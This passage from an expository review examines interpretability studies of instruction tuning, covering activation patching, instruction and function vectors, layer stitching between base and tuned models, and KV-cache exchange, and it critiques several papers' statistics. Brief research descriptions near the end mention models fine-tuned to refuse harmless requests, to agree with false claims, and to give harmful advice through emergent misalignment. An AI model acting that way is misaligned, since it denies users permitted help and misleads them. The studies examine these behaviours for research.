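Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring a lost behaviour tests whether a component is sufficient for it, while disrupting an intact behaviour tests whether the component is necessary. Patching from the tuned model to the base model therefore tests sufficiency, and patching from base to tuned tests necessity. Prakash and colleagues patched between models only from tuned to base. Tests of necessity can understate a component's role, since other heads may compensate for its loss. Without the position transmitters, the full LLaMA still scored 23%, compared with 2% for the isolated circuit.

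The choice of measure can also affect how much a component seems to contribute. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several measures, including one that varies smoothly with the logits. Accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes, so a slight push towards "apple" can affect it if "apple" was just behind "computer", while a much larger push may have no effect if "apple" was far behind. Prakash and colleagues reported accuracy for their cross-model patches, so a group of heads that seemed to contribute little may have moved LLaMA towards the right object without making it answer correctly.

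## How the instruction is summarised inside the model

The middle-layer heads that Sun and colleagues identified seem to gather a signal about the instruction and pass it on. If a model gathers that signal at a single token, researchers should be able to copy the model's state at that token and use it in place of the instruction. The obvious candidate is the instruction's last token, because its state can draw on the whole instruction but not on the text after it. In "Fix grammar errors: She go to school yesterday.", that token is the colon.

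*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) calls this state an instruction vector. The paper examines whether models summarise an instruction "eagerly", before they reach the text it applies to, or work it out only while processing that text. It tests the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

### Instruction vectors in front of a bare query

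The main tasks come in pairs that share a query but need different answers. For an adjective such as "hot", one instruction asks for the antonym and the other for the comparative. For an animal, one asks for its typical colour and the other asks whether it can fly. Each task has about 200 examples, which a language model wrote and the researchers checked. They added four tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests: judging metaphors, interpreting indirect answers, counting objects and spotting sarcasm. Most of the models gave an appropriate kind of answer, such as the name of a colour, more than half the time on most tasks.

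The patching test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the instruction and the query, and record the residual-stream vector at the instruction's last token, which is always a full stop or a colon.
2. Run the same model on a meaningless filler token followed by the query alone.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the filler's vector at one or two layers with the recorded vector from the same layers.

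The main measure is the change in the right answer's reciprocal rank,

gain = 1/rank(patched) − 1/rank(unpatched),

where the most probable token has rank 1. A gain of 0.05 could mean that the answer rose from 20th place to 10th on every prompt, or from far down the list to first on one prompt in twenty. The largest average gain for any model and task was 0.17, so the vector helps, but it is a poor substitute for the instruction itself.

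It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the content of the instruction. In the 1-billion-parameter SFT model, patching layer 0 alone did as well on comparatives as any pair of layers. By then the full stop has passed through one layer at most, so it has had little opportunity to summarise the instruction. Perhaps an ordinary full stop is a better start to a prompt than a meaningless filler. Patching in a vector from an unrelated sentence would have tested this. A more precise control would use the paired tasks, inserting the antonym vector and checking that "cold" gains more than "hotter", but Bigoulaeva and colleagues give scores only for the answer that matches the instruction.

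They also collected 200 rephrasings of each instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the task from the vector at the last token. The probe was more than 98% accurate for every task. The last token is a punctuation mark that doesn't indicate the task, so the information must have come from earlier words. But an instruction about animals differs from one about adjectives in topic as well as task, and the probe could have used either difference.

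### Two layers together

Patching two layers often helped more than the separate effects of the two layers would suggest. On the flying task, the tuned 1-billion-parameter models gained most from layers 3 and 7 together (0.05 after SFT), and layers 3 and 4 were also among the best pairs (0.03). Either layer of a pair had much less effect by itself. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call instruction vectors superadditive, meaning that

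f(layers i and j) ≥ f(layer i) + f(layer j),

where f is the effect of a patch. If this holds in general, patching one component at a time can miss components that matter only in combination.

The significance test for the inequality has p-values below 10⁻¹⁹⁸, but it appears to contain an error. The test scored each of 100 prompts 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it didn't. The average score should have been compared with 0.5, but the published t-statistics match a comparison with 50. The p-values therefore show only that the average, which must lie between 0 and 1, differs from 50. The published results imply that the inequality held on about 39 of the 100 prompts for layers 3 and 7 in the SFT model, and on about 57 for layers 3 and 4. Ties also count as successes, so a pair of layers passes easily if one of them has no effect.

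Patching two layers together can still produce a larger average gain than the sum of their separate gains if a minority of prompts improve a great deal. The clearest case in the published scores is the 1-billion-parameter base model, where patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the score on the flying task by 0.17. Neither layer patched alone is among the ten best results, so neither can have raised the score by more than about 0.05. In other cases, the second layer was unnecessary. In the SFT model, patching layer 3 alone raised the score on antonyms by 0.14, as much as patching any pair.

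Measuring effects by reciprocal rank can also make them look superadditive. Suppose either of two patches moves the answer from 100th place to 10th, and both together move it to first. Each patch alone raises the score by 0.09, but together they raise it by 0.99, even if their effects on the answer's logit only add. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report superadditive effects on logits, which are better evidence that the patches interact.

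This may simply be because the query's tokens read the filler's position at every layer. If researchers patch only layer 7, the query's tokens still read a meaningless filler in the earlier layers. If they patch only layer 3, the state at that position passes through the later layers without the instruction's other words, which it would normally continue to read. Patching both layers gives the query a more complete copy of what the instruction would have supplied.

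### Paths from the instruction to the answer

Because single patches may mislead when components work in combination, Bigoulaeva and colleagues devised a method that needs no patching. A feed-forward layer is nonlinear in general, but for one particular input it acts like a fixed matrix. If the layer uses ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, its output is

FeedForward(x) = W₂ D W₁ x,

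where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The researchers fix the attention weights and the normalisation in the same way. The whole network then becomes a sum of linear paths, each leading from one prompt token to the output.

At every layer, a path stays at its position or moves to a later one through an attention head, and it passes through the feed-forward layer or skips it. With 16 heads there are 34 options per layer, and 16 layers give more than 10²⁴ paths. To make the search manageable, the researchers followed each head only from the token it attended to most. They kept a path if its contribution to the output alone placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

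The instruction's last token generally had more of these paths than any other token in the prompt. The exception was the flying task, where the first full stop had the most. The instruction for that task has two sentences: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." This is some evidence for eager processing, because the first sentence is already a complete instruction.

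The researchers then counted how often each head appeared in the paths from the instruction's last token. For antonyms, comparatives and colours, the pattern was almost the same in layers 0–3 but differed between tasks in later layers. They conclude that the early layers build an instruction vector using mostly the same heads for any instruction, and that this vector acts as a "circuit selector", selecting the later components that solve the task.

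The observation is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't establish it. A path counts only if it promotes the right answer, which is "cold" in one task and "hotter" in the other. Late heads write information close to the final answer, so different heads would probably appear in the count even if the model ran much the same computation for both tasks. The colour task also has different queries. Fixing the attention weights also removes the step at which selection would happen, since the method records what a head copied but not why it attended there. To show selection, the researchers would need to swap one instruction vector for another and see whether the later heads change.

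The method also leaves out a lot because it follows only the strongest attention connection. If a head with an attention sink gives 60% of its attention to the first token and 30% to the end of the instruction, the method ignores the 30%. Memory limits restricted the path tracing to the 1-billion-parameter models.

### Circuit selection in base and tuned models

Bigoulaeva and colleagues make their most important claim about instruction tuning in the paper's introduction. They write that a pretrained model can build the same summaries, but that tuning is "indispensable for introducing the circuit-selection ability into those digests". If so, the base model would already represent the request at the colon in "Fix grammar errors:", but the rest of its computation would not depend on that representation in the right way. This would be a precise version of the routing account.

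The rest of the paper offers little support for it. The chart of head activity is labelled "OLMo2-1B", the name used for the base model in the tables. If the chart does show the base model, the pattern that supposedly reveals circuit selection exists before tuning. If it shows a tuned model, the paper has no matching chart of the base model for comparison. In the abstract, Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the vectors circuit selectors without attributing this role to tuning. They presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2026.

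The patching scores do cover all three versions. If an instruction vector could select a circuit only after tuning, inserting the vector should help the tuned models far more than the base model. The table shows each model's best result on the paired tasks.

| Size and task | Rank gain: base | SFT | DPO | Logit change: base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | −5.42 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
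| 1B, comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −5.94 | 1.46 | 2.11 |
| 1B, colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| 1B, flying | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.40 | 4.18 | 3.73 |
| 7B, antonym | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.84 | 0.87 |
| 7B, comparative | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −3.00 | −1.75 | −0.12 |
| 7B, colour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.75 | 1.91 |
| 7B, flying | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 4.11 | 5.36 |

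On rank, the base models gained about as much as the tuned ones, and on the flying task the small base model gained more than three times as much. The BIG-bench results are similar. The small base model gained 0.13 on metaphors and 0.10 on sarcasm, while neither of its tuned versions gained more than 0.01 on either task.

The logit results on the paired tasks support the claim, since the right answer's logit always rose more in the tuned models. But a model's choice depends on how that logit compares with those of other tokens. In the small base model, the best patch for antonyms lowered the right answer's logit by 5.42, yet other patches improved the answer's rank, so competing tokens' logits must have fallen even more. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on rank because a large vector can raise every logit. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the base model has the logit advantage on all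 four BIG-bench tasks. On object counting, for example, its best change was 8.72, against 0.17 after SFT and 0.18 after DPO.

There may also be a problem with the logits for the paired tasks. Patching only the last layer at the filler should change nothing, because no later layer uses that state, and in the small models' BIG-bench results the change is zero. For the flying task, however, the same patch changed the small base model's logit by −0.74. These scores may include a constant offset, which would make comparisons between models unreliable.

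The rank gains are also an imperfect comparison, because a tuned model may rank the right answer higher before the patch, which leaves less room for improvement. The paper doesn't give the starting ranks. Still, the results fit better with a base model that already builds instruction vectors and can make some use of them than with one that can't use them. This is less surprising for OLMo 2 than for most base models, because its mid-training included billions of tokens of instructions.

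### Function vectors from examples and instructions

Instruction vectors grew out of earlier work on prompts with examples. Todd and colleagues found in 2024 that a few attention heads carry a signal for the task that the examples imply. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) illustrates this with antonyms. Researchers extract a vector from prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow" and add it while the model processes "good:" with no examples. The model then outputs "bad". Todd and colleagues call such vectors function vectors.

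Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the method to instructions. For each head, the original method averages the output at the prompt's last token over prompts that the model answers correctly. It then takes a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers, replaces the head's output with that average, and measures

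effect = p(right answer, with replacement) − p(right answer, without replacement).

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks. To extract one from instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced the examples with short instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals". They replaced the shuffled examples with random tokens of similar probability, fragments of Wikipedia articles, or instructions for other tasks. They tested about 50 simple tasks, mostly with Llama 3 models, and added the vector about a third of the way through the network.

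With no instruction or examples in the prompt, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Each vector is an average over many queries, so it can't contain a specific answer such as the capital of Egypt. It can only indicate that the task is to name capitals, and the model has to find the answer. This is an advantage over patches that may already contain the answer.

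The models mostly used different attention heads for examples and instructions. Of the top 20 heads for each, 7 were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Chance would give about 0.4 in the larger model, so the overlap is real but small. The instruction heads also had smaller individual effects, which suggests that more heads contribute. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one, though adding the same vector twice sometimes did about as well.

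A common representation of the task could exist in heads that this search misses. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the heads with the largest causal effects with those that represent a concept in the same way across prompt formats, and found almost no overlap between the top 20 of each kind. Davidson and colleagues also say they can't rule out a common representation.

Tuning changed the instruction heads more than the example heads. The heads that appeared only in the instruction set were on average several layers deeper than the example heads in the base models, but at almost the same depth in the tuned models. The number of heads common to both sets didn't change, and neither did the similarity of their outputs for examples and instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that tuning leaves the mechanism for examples unchanged and adds another way to infer the task. This resembles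 the new-capability account, but tuning may have given existing heads a larger role, since the heads that matter for instructions also play a minor part in processing examples. Vectors built from instruction heads and example activations mostly worked better than those built from example heads and instruction activations.

The three kinds of uninformative text could help test the recognition account. An instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task, but random tokens don't. Heads that matter only in comparison with random tokens may detect that the prompt contains an instruction, while heads that matter in both comparisons may identify which task the instruction describes. Davidson and colleagues point out this difference but average over all three kinds in their main results, so those results don't show which function tuning changes.

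### Function vectors from tuned models in base models

Bigoulaeva and colleagues take instruction vectors from the end of the instruction, before the query. Davidson and colleagues take function vectors from the end of the whole prompt, where the model is about to answer. A model could form an instruction vector and still fail to turn it into a function vector. Base models may have difficulty with this step, since their own function vectors from instructions were usually less effective than those of tuned models.

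The OLMo 2 models show when this improves. Function vectors from examples worked in every version. Those from instructions were weakest in the base model, improved after SFT and again after DPO, and changed little in the final stage of reinforcement learning. (Davidson and colleagues treat the DPO model as a later stage than the SFT model, whereas Bigoulaeva and colleagues state that it had no SFT. The first description fits the usual order of post-training, so the scores for the DPO model probably reflect both stages.)

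Part of the base models' disadvantage could come from where Davidson and colleagues added the vector. A base model's instruction heads are deeper, so adding their outputs a third of the way through the network places them further from where they normally appear. This seems to have mattered for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose instruction vectors did poorly at that depth. But when the researchers used the best layer for each model, the overall pattern stayed the same.

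They then added the tuned models' vectors to the base models. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B, the base model became almost as accurate as the tuned model was when given the same kind of vector. In the Llama 3.2 models, the effect was minimal or slightly negative, even though the 3-billion-parameter base model responded well to its own vectors. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) also found that vectors from tuned models can help base models follow constraints on a response.

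These transfers worked better than those of Du and colleagues, perhaps because adding a vector leaves the base model's own information in place. The usual problems with patching still apply, and a tuned vector might include a general bias towards short answers. But that bias couldn't determine whether the base model translates a word or gives its antonym.

The result helps assess the circuit-selector claim, which has two possible meanings. It could mean that only a tuned model's later layers can respond to a task signal, which the transfers contradict for three of the base models. It could also mean that tuning improves the signal itself. The transfers support this reading, but it implies that base models don't build "the same" summaries. The second reading seems more likely for simple tasks, and it fits the routing account well because the base model can do the task once it receives a suitable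 signal.

The base model's signal may also be present but too weak. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reports that increasing the activation of the heads that represent a task led a model to answer correctly on some of the prompts it had failed. Davidson and colleagues tested only tasks with short answers, such as capitals, antonyms and translations of single words. It is less clear whether one added vector could also get a base model to write a whole email, because the vector would have to keep influencing the text long after the first word.

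## Combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of the other

When researchers add a tuned model's function vector to a base model, the base model's later layers finish the task. The reverse arrangement feeds the output of a base model's early layers into a tuned model's late layers. It tests whether the changes tuning made to the late layers work on their own or depend on changes it made to earlier layers.

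Researchers call the joining of one network's lower layers to another's upper layers model stitching, and Lenc and Vedaldi proposed a version of it in 2015. In the general form given in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the combined network computes

output = top_A(g(bottom_B(x))),

where bottom_B is the first part of network B, top_A is the last part of network A, and g is a small trained layer that converts B's internal states into a form that A can use. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) measures the mismatch by the stitching penalty, which is how much more often the combined network errs than network A does alone. The layer g should be too simple to do any of the task itself. But Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that some small image networks reached high accuracy even when the joined layers came from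 very different depths. They suspect that g doesn't recreate the states the upper layers normally receive, and instead finds different ones that happen to work.

A base model and the model tuned from it already have matching vectors, so their layers can be joined without a stitching layer, which might add computation of its own. But as with single patches, a bad result is ambiguous. The late layers may need something that only the tuned early layers compute, or tuning may have rotated the vectors so that they no longer fit the other model's late layers.

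### Four combinations of early and late layers

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026; not the Zhou of *LIMA*) ran all four combinations of early and late layers from a base model and its tuned descendant. The split is at about 60% of the network's depth, or layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The early layers process the whole text and pass their output vectors at every position to the late layers, which compute their own keys and values from them.

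Each measurement concerns one token. Both models continue the same prompt, always taking the most probable token, until they first disagree. Suppose that after "Fix grammar errors: She go to school yesterday." the tuned model's next token is "She", while the base model's is "He", the start of another faulty sentence. The margin is then

Y(early, late) = logit("She") − logit("He").

Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones has one effect when the early layers are the base model's, and another when they are the tuned model's:

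Δ_base = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

Δ_tuned = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

C = Δ_tuned − Δ_base.

If C is near zero, the tuned model's late layers work about equally well on either model's early-layer states. If C is positive, they work better on the tuned model's states.

Zhou measured C in five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The 600 prompts covered conversation, explicit formatting requests and safety. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.76 logits to the margin on base states and 2.44 on tuned states. C, the difference, is therefore 1.68, and the effect on base states was about 31% of the effect on tuned states. C was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral, and the percentage ranged from about 20% to 44%.

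The total shift from the base model to the tuned model averaged 4.99 logits, so subtraction gives the margin for the remaining combination. The table shows each average margin relative to the intact base model.

| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | 0 | 0.76 |
| Tuned early layers | 2.55 | 4.99 |

Zhou describes C as the late layers' dependence on earlier computation, but the formula is symmetric, so one could equally describe C as the early changes' dependence on the late ones. The tuned early layers add 2.55 logits when followed by the base model's late layers and 4.23 when followed by the tuned ones, again a difference of 1.68.

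The lower left cell matters most for the routing account. With tuned early layers, the base model's late layers get about halfway to the tuned model's preference, and in nearly half of the cases they rank the tuned model's token first. The tuned late layers do much worse on base states. They change the most probable token in 49% of cases but bring the tuned model's token to the top in only 22%, so more than half of the changes are to a token that neither full model ranks first. Late layers that tuning never changed can evidently use much of what the tuned early layers supply, as the routing account predicts. However, the early part contains more than half of the network and may already have computed some of the answer.

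### Seven descendants of the same base model

Large late effects don't always come with a large C. Zhou compared seven published models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and the same cut for each. They include Meta's Instruct model, three successive checkpoints of the Allen Institute's Tulu 3, and OpenMath2, which Nvidia researchers tuned on math problems. The table shows the separate effects for prompts that give instructions or request a format, and C for all 1,400 prompts.

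| Model | Late effect on base states | Late effect on own states | C, instructions and formats | C, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | 1.41 | 1.05 | −0.36 | −0.54 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Meta Instruct | 1.02 | 2.07 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 1.07 | 2.20 | 1.13 | 1.73 |
| Tulu 3, final | 1.04 | 2.41 | 1.37 | 2.20 |

The other two, Hermes-3 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 1.65 and 1.39 on all prompts.

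On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers added 3.43 logits when run on the base model's states and 3.28 when run on states from OpenMath2's own early layers. The difference, C, was −0.15, which is compatible with zero. The instruction-following models averaged a C of 1.67 on the same prompts, so the prompts don't account for OpenMath2's low value. What OpenMath2's late layers learned was substantial and worked just as well on states from early layers without the mathematics training. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already supply useful candidates for the next token, which the tuned late layers then refine.

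That explanation is reasonable for the first token on which the models disagree, which might concern the wording of a solution more than its mathematics. It is less convincing for longer text. When Zhou scored eight further tokens, OpenMath2's C was −4.67 with the tuned model's output layer and +1.81 with the base model's. For the five base and tuned pairs, C at the first disagreement was nearly the same with either output layer (1.68 and 1.70).

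In the Tulu series, C grew at every stage. The late layers' effect on base states stopped growing after DPO, while their effect on the model's own states kept rising. The effect on base states therefore fell from 68% of the effect on the model's own states after SFT to 43% in the final model. These figures use the tokens where each checkpoint disagreed with the base model, and those tokens differ between checkpoints. Zhou therefore also scored all three checkpoints on the tokens where the final model first departs from the base. C was 0.42 after SFT, 1.22 after DPO and 1.46 at the end. OLMo 2 showed a similar rise, from 0.77 to 1.63 to 1.92. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the SFT models, because they agreed with the final model's choice only about 60% of the time and so had a smaller effect to divide between early and late layers.

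The last increase may come from a change in attention below the cut. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that sycophancy towards wrong answers suggested in the prompt grew between the DPO and final checkpoints of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. In six middle layers, they replaced each checkpoint's attention patterns with the other's, keeping its weights the same. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In Tulu, the six layers were 10 to 15, so the change in attention would alter the states that reach Zhou's late layers.

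The controls only partly narrow down the location. In Tulu, random sets of layers that included layer 17 moved the effect by as much as the chosen six did. Once Gupta and colleagues excluded that layer and the others they already suspected, all 20 random sets in each series moved it by less than 30%. Layer 17 is below the cut at layer 19, but nobody has tested whether these changes in attention raise C.

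Comparing published models can't establish which property of training determines C, because the models differ in several ways at once. OpenMath2 and Meta's Instruct model differ in their data, training objectives, size of weight changes and order of training stages, and each Tulu checkpoint inherits the effects of all earlier stages. Zhou did rule out that any further training makes C positive. Two versions of the base model with additional pretraining, one on code and one on biomedical text, had values of −0.002 and 0.018 on the general prompts, although both had improved in their own domains. The biomedical version reached 0.28 on biomedical prompts, so C also depends on how closely a prompt matches the training.

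### Ordinary instructions and meaningless codes

To isolate one property, Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical responses to differently worded requests. Each training example contained a short problem and a request for the answer in plain text, reversed spelling, or one of two structured data formats, JSON and XML. One model in each pair received the request for a form as an ordinary sentence, while the other received a meaningless code such as "::DAX::" and had to learn from the examples which form each code stood for. The problems, target responses and training settings were the same for both models.

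Each model was trained with LoRA on 1,928 examples. Three pairs came from each of two base models, and each pair used a different random seed. The test used 468 new prompts and measured the margin between the correct token and the base model's top alternative at the first token of the response. All the models had learned the task and used the right form at least 99.8% of the time.

| Base model and seed | C, ordinary instruction | C, code | Difference |
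|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, second | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, third | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The codes raised C by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. The increase varied widely between seeds, but all six pairs changed in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times if the codes made no difference. The weight changes were nearly equal in size within each base model, so the codes did not raise C simply by requiring larger updates.

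The increase in C shows that the early layers learned at least part of the mapping from codes to meanings. Information about which code is in the prompt also reaches the late layers, so they could have learned the whole mapping on their own, but then C would have stayed about the same.

In five of the six Llama models, however, C is negative, which means that the tuned late layers added more on base states than on tuned ones. This is probably because the tuned early layers had already pushed the model towards JSON, leaving the late layers less to add. For the first two Llama pairs, then, the codes made the halves less redundant, but this doesn't show that the late layers needed the tuned early ones. Zhou accordingly claims only a shift towards greater dependence, not that every new kind of request produces a positive C.

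Zhou interprets the shift as routing. The base model already represents the format requested by "Answer in JSON", so late layers tuned to respond to that request can work on the base model's states. The base model has no such representation for a new code until training creates one, so late layers that rely on it fail without the tuned early layers. This interpretation fits the results, but C measures only how two blocks of layers combine. It does not identify the components involved or show that the early layers contain a signal that selects the form.

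The base model's late layers were probably much worse at using the tuned early layers' output for codes such as "::DAX::" than for ordinary instructions. When tuned late layers replaced the base ones on tuned states, the share of prompts where the correct token ranked first rose by 53 percentage points more for codes than for ordinary instructions in Qwen, and by 41 points more in Llama. The intact models nearly always used the right form in both cases, so the larger rise probably reflects how poorly the base late layers had handled codes. This complicates the interpretation that the early layers merely translate "::DAX::" into the base model's existing representation of the request for JSON, since the base late layers should then be able to use it as they would an ordinary instruction. Either the translation was incomplete at the cut, or training had created a signal that only the tuned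 late layers could use.

It is also unclear how much the experiment explains about ordinary instruction tuning, in which users make their requests in familiar language. Qwen models trained on ordinary instructions had values of C between 0.37 and 1.58, a range that includes the published Qwen3-4B pair's 1.46. The corresponding Llama models had values between −6.22 and −3.82, while the published Llama pair had 1.25. The prompts and tokens differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but something other than unfamiliar requests must contribute to C in the published Llama pair.

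Zhou changed how the wrong token was chosen after the experiment had begun. Initially, the base model's highest-scoring wrong token was taken from each model's own prompt. Because the two prompts in a pair differed, so did the token, in all but 2 of 468 cases. Zhou then switched to a shared reference prompt and rescored the one run that was already complete. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result for Qwen still depends on the choice of wrong token. Using only the correct token's logit, the codes raised C by 4.13 in Llama, much as before, but by only 2.15 in Qwen, with an interval of 0.06 to 5.05.

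### Checks on the combined models

As with other patches, the late layers of a combined model may receive abnormal states, and C could measure this disturbance rather than anything organised by tuning. Suppose the base model favours "He" by 1.5 logits, the tuned model favours "She" by 3.5, and both combinations are so disrupted that they favour neither. C is then 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, even though the late layers do not depend on any particular signal. The averages for the five pairs rule out this extreme case, because the two combinations differ by 1.79 logits, but a milder disturbance could still inflate C. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models judge authorship, found that exchanging states can even push a model beyond both of the originals.

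Zhou tested several versions of this objection. To check whether tuning had merely rotated the vectors, Zhou found the rotation that best aligned the two models' states on half of the prompts, then applied it to the other half. C was 1.61 before the alignment and 1.62 after it, so a single rotation does not explain the result, though rotations that vary with the kind of input could still contribute. When Zhou moved from base states to tuned states in small steps, C increased smoothly, with no sudden breakdown. Random changes of matching size produced an effect 0.31 times as large as the real one, which is much smaller but not negligible.

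C varied little when the cut was at 40%, 50% or 60% of the network's depth, averaging between 1.67 and 1.80. It then fell steadily to 0.84 at 90% and 0.34 when only the final layer was exchanged, but it stayed positive in all five families at every cut tested. The late layers' dependence on earlier computation therefore has no sharp boundary, and no particular layer marks the start of a separate instruction-following module.

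In the main test, the models disagree after text that both would have written. To check whether this mattered, Zhou let each model write its own continuation and tested later points where the two models preferred different tokens. In four families, C was 1.51 after the tuned model's text and 1.49 after the base model's. At randomly chosen later disagreements along the original continuations, C was 56% of its value at the first disagreement. The main test's figure of 1.68 therefore comes from tokens where the effect is especially large, and the typical effect is probably smaller.

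The signal that the late layers miss on base states also seems to have a fairly simple structure. For five descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou took the differences between tuned and base states just before layer 29 and found their 256 main directions. Adding only the part of the difference that lies along these directions restored 63% of the missing margin on new prompts, while random vectors restored none. Directions from the wrong descendant also had some effect, so the signal may be partly common to different tuned models. For suggested answers, Gupta and colleagues found that adding just one direction at layer 12 of the Llama base model made it adopt the suggested answer 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the SFT model. However, the altered base model also answered fewer questions correctly when no answer was suggested.

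Separately trained layers sometimes fit together well. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method for combining two models tuned from the same base, one on a language and the other on mathematics in English. The combined model takes its top and bottom layers from the language-tuned model and its middle layers from the mathematics-tuned model. The researchers added averaged layers at the joins as a buffer but found no significant benefit, perhaps because neither model had trained long enough to move far from the base.

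The fit between layers can also change within a single training run. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, combined early and late layers from pretrained speech-recognition models and their fine-tuned versions. The mismatch was large when fine-tuning had temporarily ruined the model's accuracy, and generally smaller by the tenth update, as accuracy recovered. A large mismatch between two checkpoints may therefore partly reflect a temporary disruption in training, not just what the model learned.

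### Raw prompts and single tokens

Zhou gave both models the prompts without a chat template. This was sensible for the base models, since four of the six that Gupta and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions answered few correctly in chat format. But the template affects the tuned models' late computation. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), an earlier paper, measures how far each layer's provisional prediction is from the model's final one, and found that tuned models' predictions settled later than base models'. On identical text, the difference in the late layers was 1.18 nats (a unit of KL divergence) with the template and 0.55 without it. If C behaves the same way, raw prompts understate it.

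The test also covers very little text at a time. Zhou extended it to eight further tokens by scoring fixed continuations from the two models, and C rose from 1.17 to 2.71 on the same cases in Llama's instruction-tuned descendants. A separate experiment on GSM8K shows that the first disagreement can affect what follows. Meta's Instruct model solved 74.9% of the problems when it had to use its own token at the first disagreement with the base model, and 71.7% when it had to use the base model's token. The final Tulu model scored 80.9% and 78.4% in the same two conditions. No combined model wrote its own response in either experiment, so the results don't show whether one would follow an instruction.

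In one experiment in the earlier paper, a modified model did write freely. Zhou replaced the late feed-forward layers of a tuned Gemma 3 model with those of its base model, leaving attention and everything else unchanged. In blind comparisons on prompts that called for an assistant's tone, the intact model won 94.7% of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the intact model's accuracy was 51.7% and the modified model's was 48.3%. On a set of reasoning problems, the modified model did better, with 92.5% against 85.0%. Replacing early feed-forward layers left the tone unchanged.

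We would expect this if tuning had changed how the model presents its answers but left most of its knowledge unchanged. However, Zhou chose Gemma because its late layers had the largest effect, and for the other families the paper reports only changes in the timing of predictions. Both papers are preprints by a single author, and other researchers do not appear to have repeated the four-way comparison.

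## Exchanging the stored states of the prompt

Joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another splits the network by depth, so each part still handles both the prompt and the response. Researchers can also split the work by position, with one model processing the prompt and the other writing the response. After a model processes "Fix grammar errors: She go to school yesterday.", its cached keys and values contain everything it can still use from the prompt. If a base model continues from the tuned model's cache and writes "She went to school yesterday.", tuning mattered mainly for processing the prompt. If it adds another faulty sentence instead, writing the response must also require the tuned weights.

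### Twelve trained behaviours

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged caches in both directions between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it. They call the first model "base", but all three they used (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) had already been instruction-tuned, so "starting model" is a safer name. Each copy received narrow training on one task. The experiments show how training adds a behaviour to a model that already answers requests, so they bear on instruction tuning only by analogy.

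The copies were trained with LoRA on 12 tasks of three kinds:

- **Conventions:** answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and showing the reasoning for a mathematics problem despite an instruction to give only the final number.
- **Dispositions:** agreeing with false claims, and three versions of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects too.
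- **Capabilities:** turning shipping records into JSON, parsing sentences into a formal structure, and converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling into phonetic symbols.

Loos and Eberle replaced three amounts of the receiving model's cache: the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the whole text, including each response token once the model had generated it. In every case, the receiving model used its own weights to choose the response tokens. Including the last prompt token in the exchange doesn't change the probabilities for the first response token, because the receiving model has to process that prompt token itself to predict the first response token. It can affect the response only from the second token on, when the model can use the stored state of the last prompt token.

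Each model gave 20 responses to each of 43 to 150 prompts per task.

### Conventions travel with the cache

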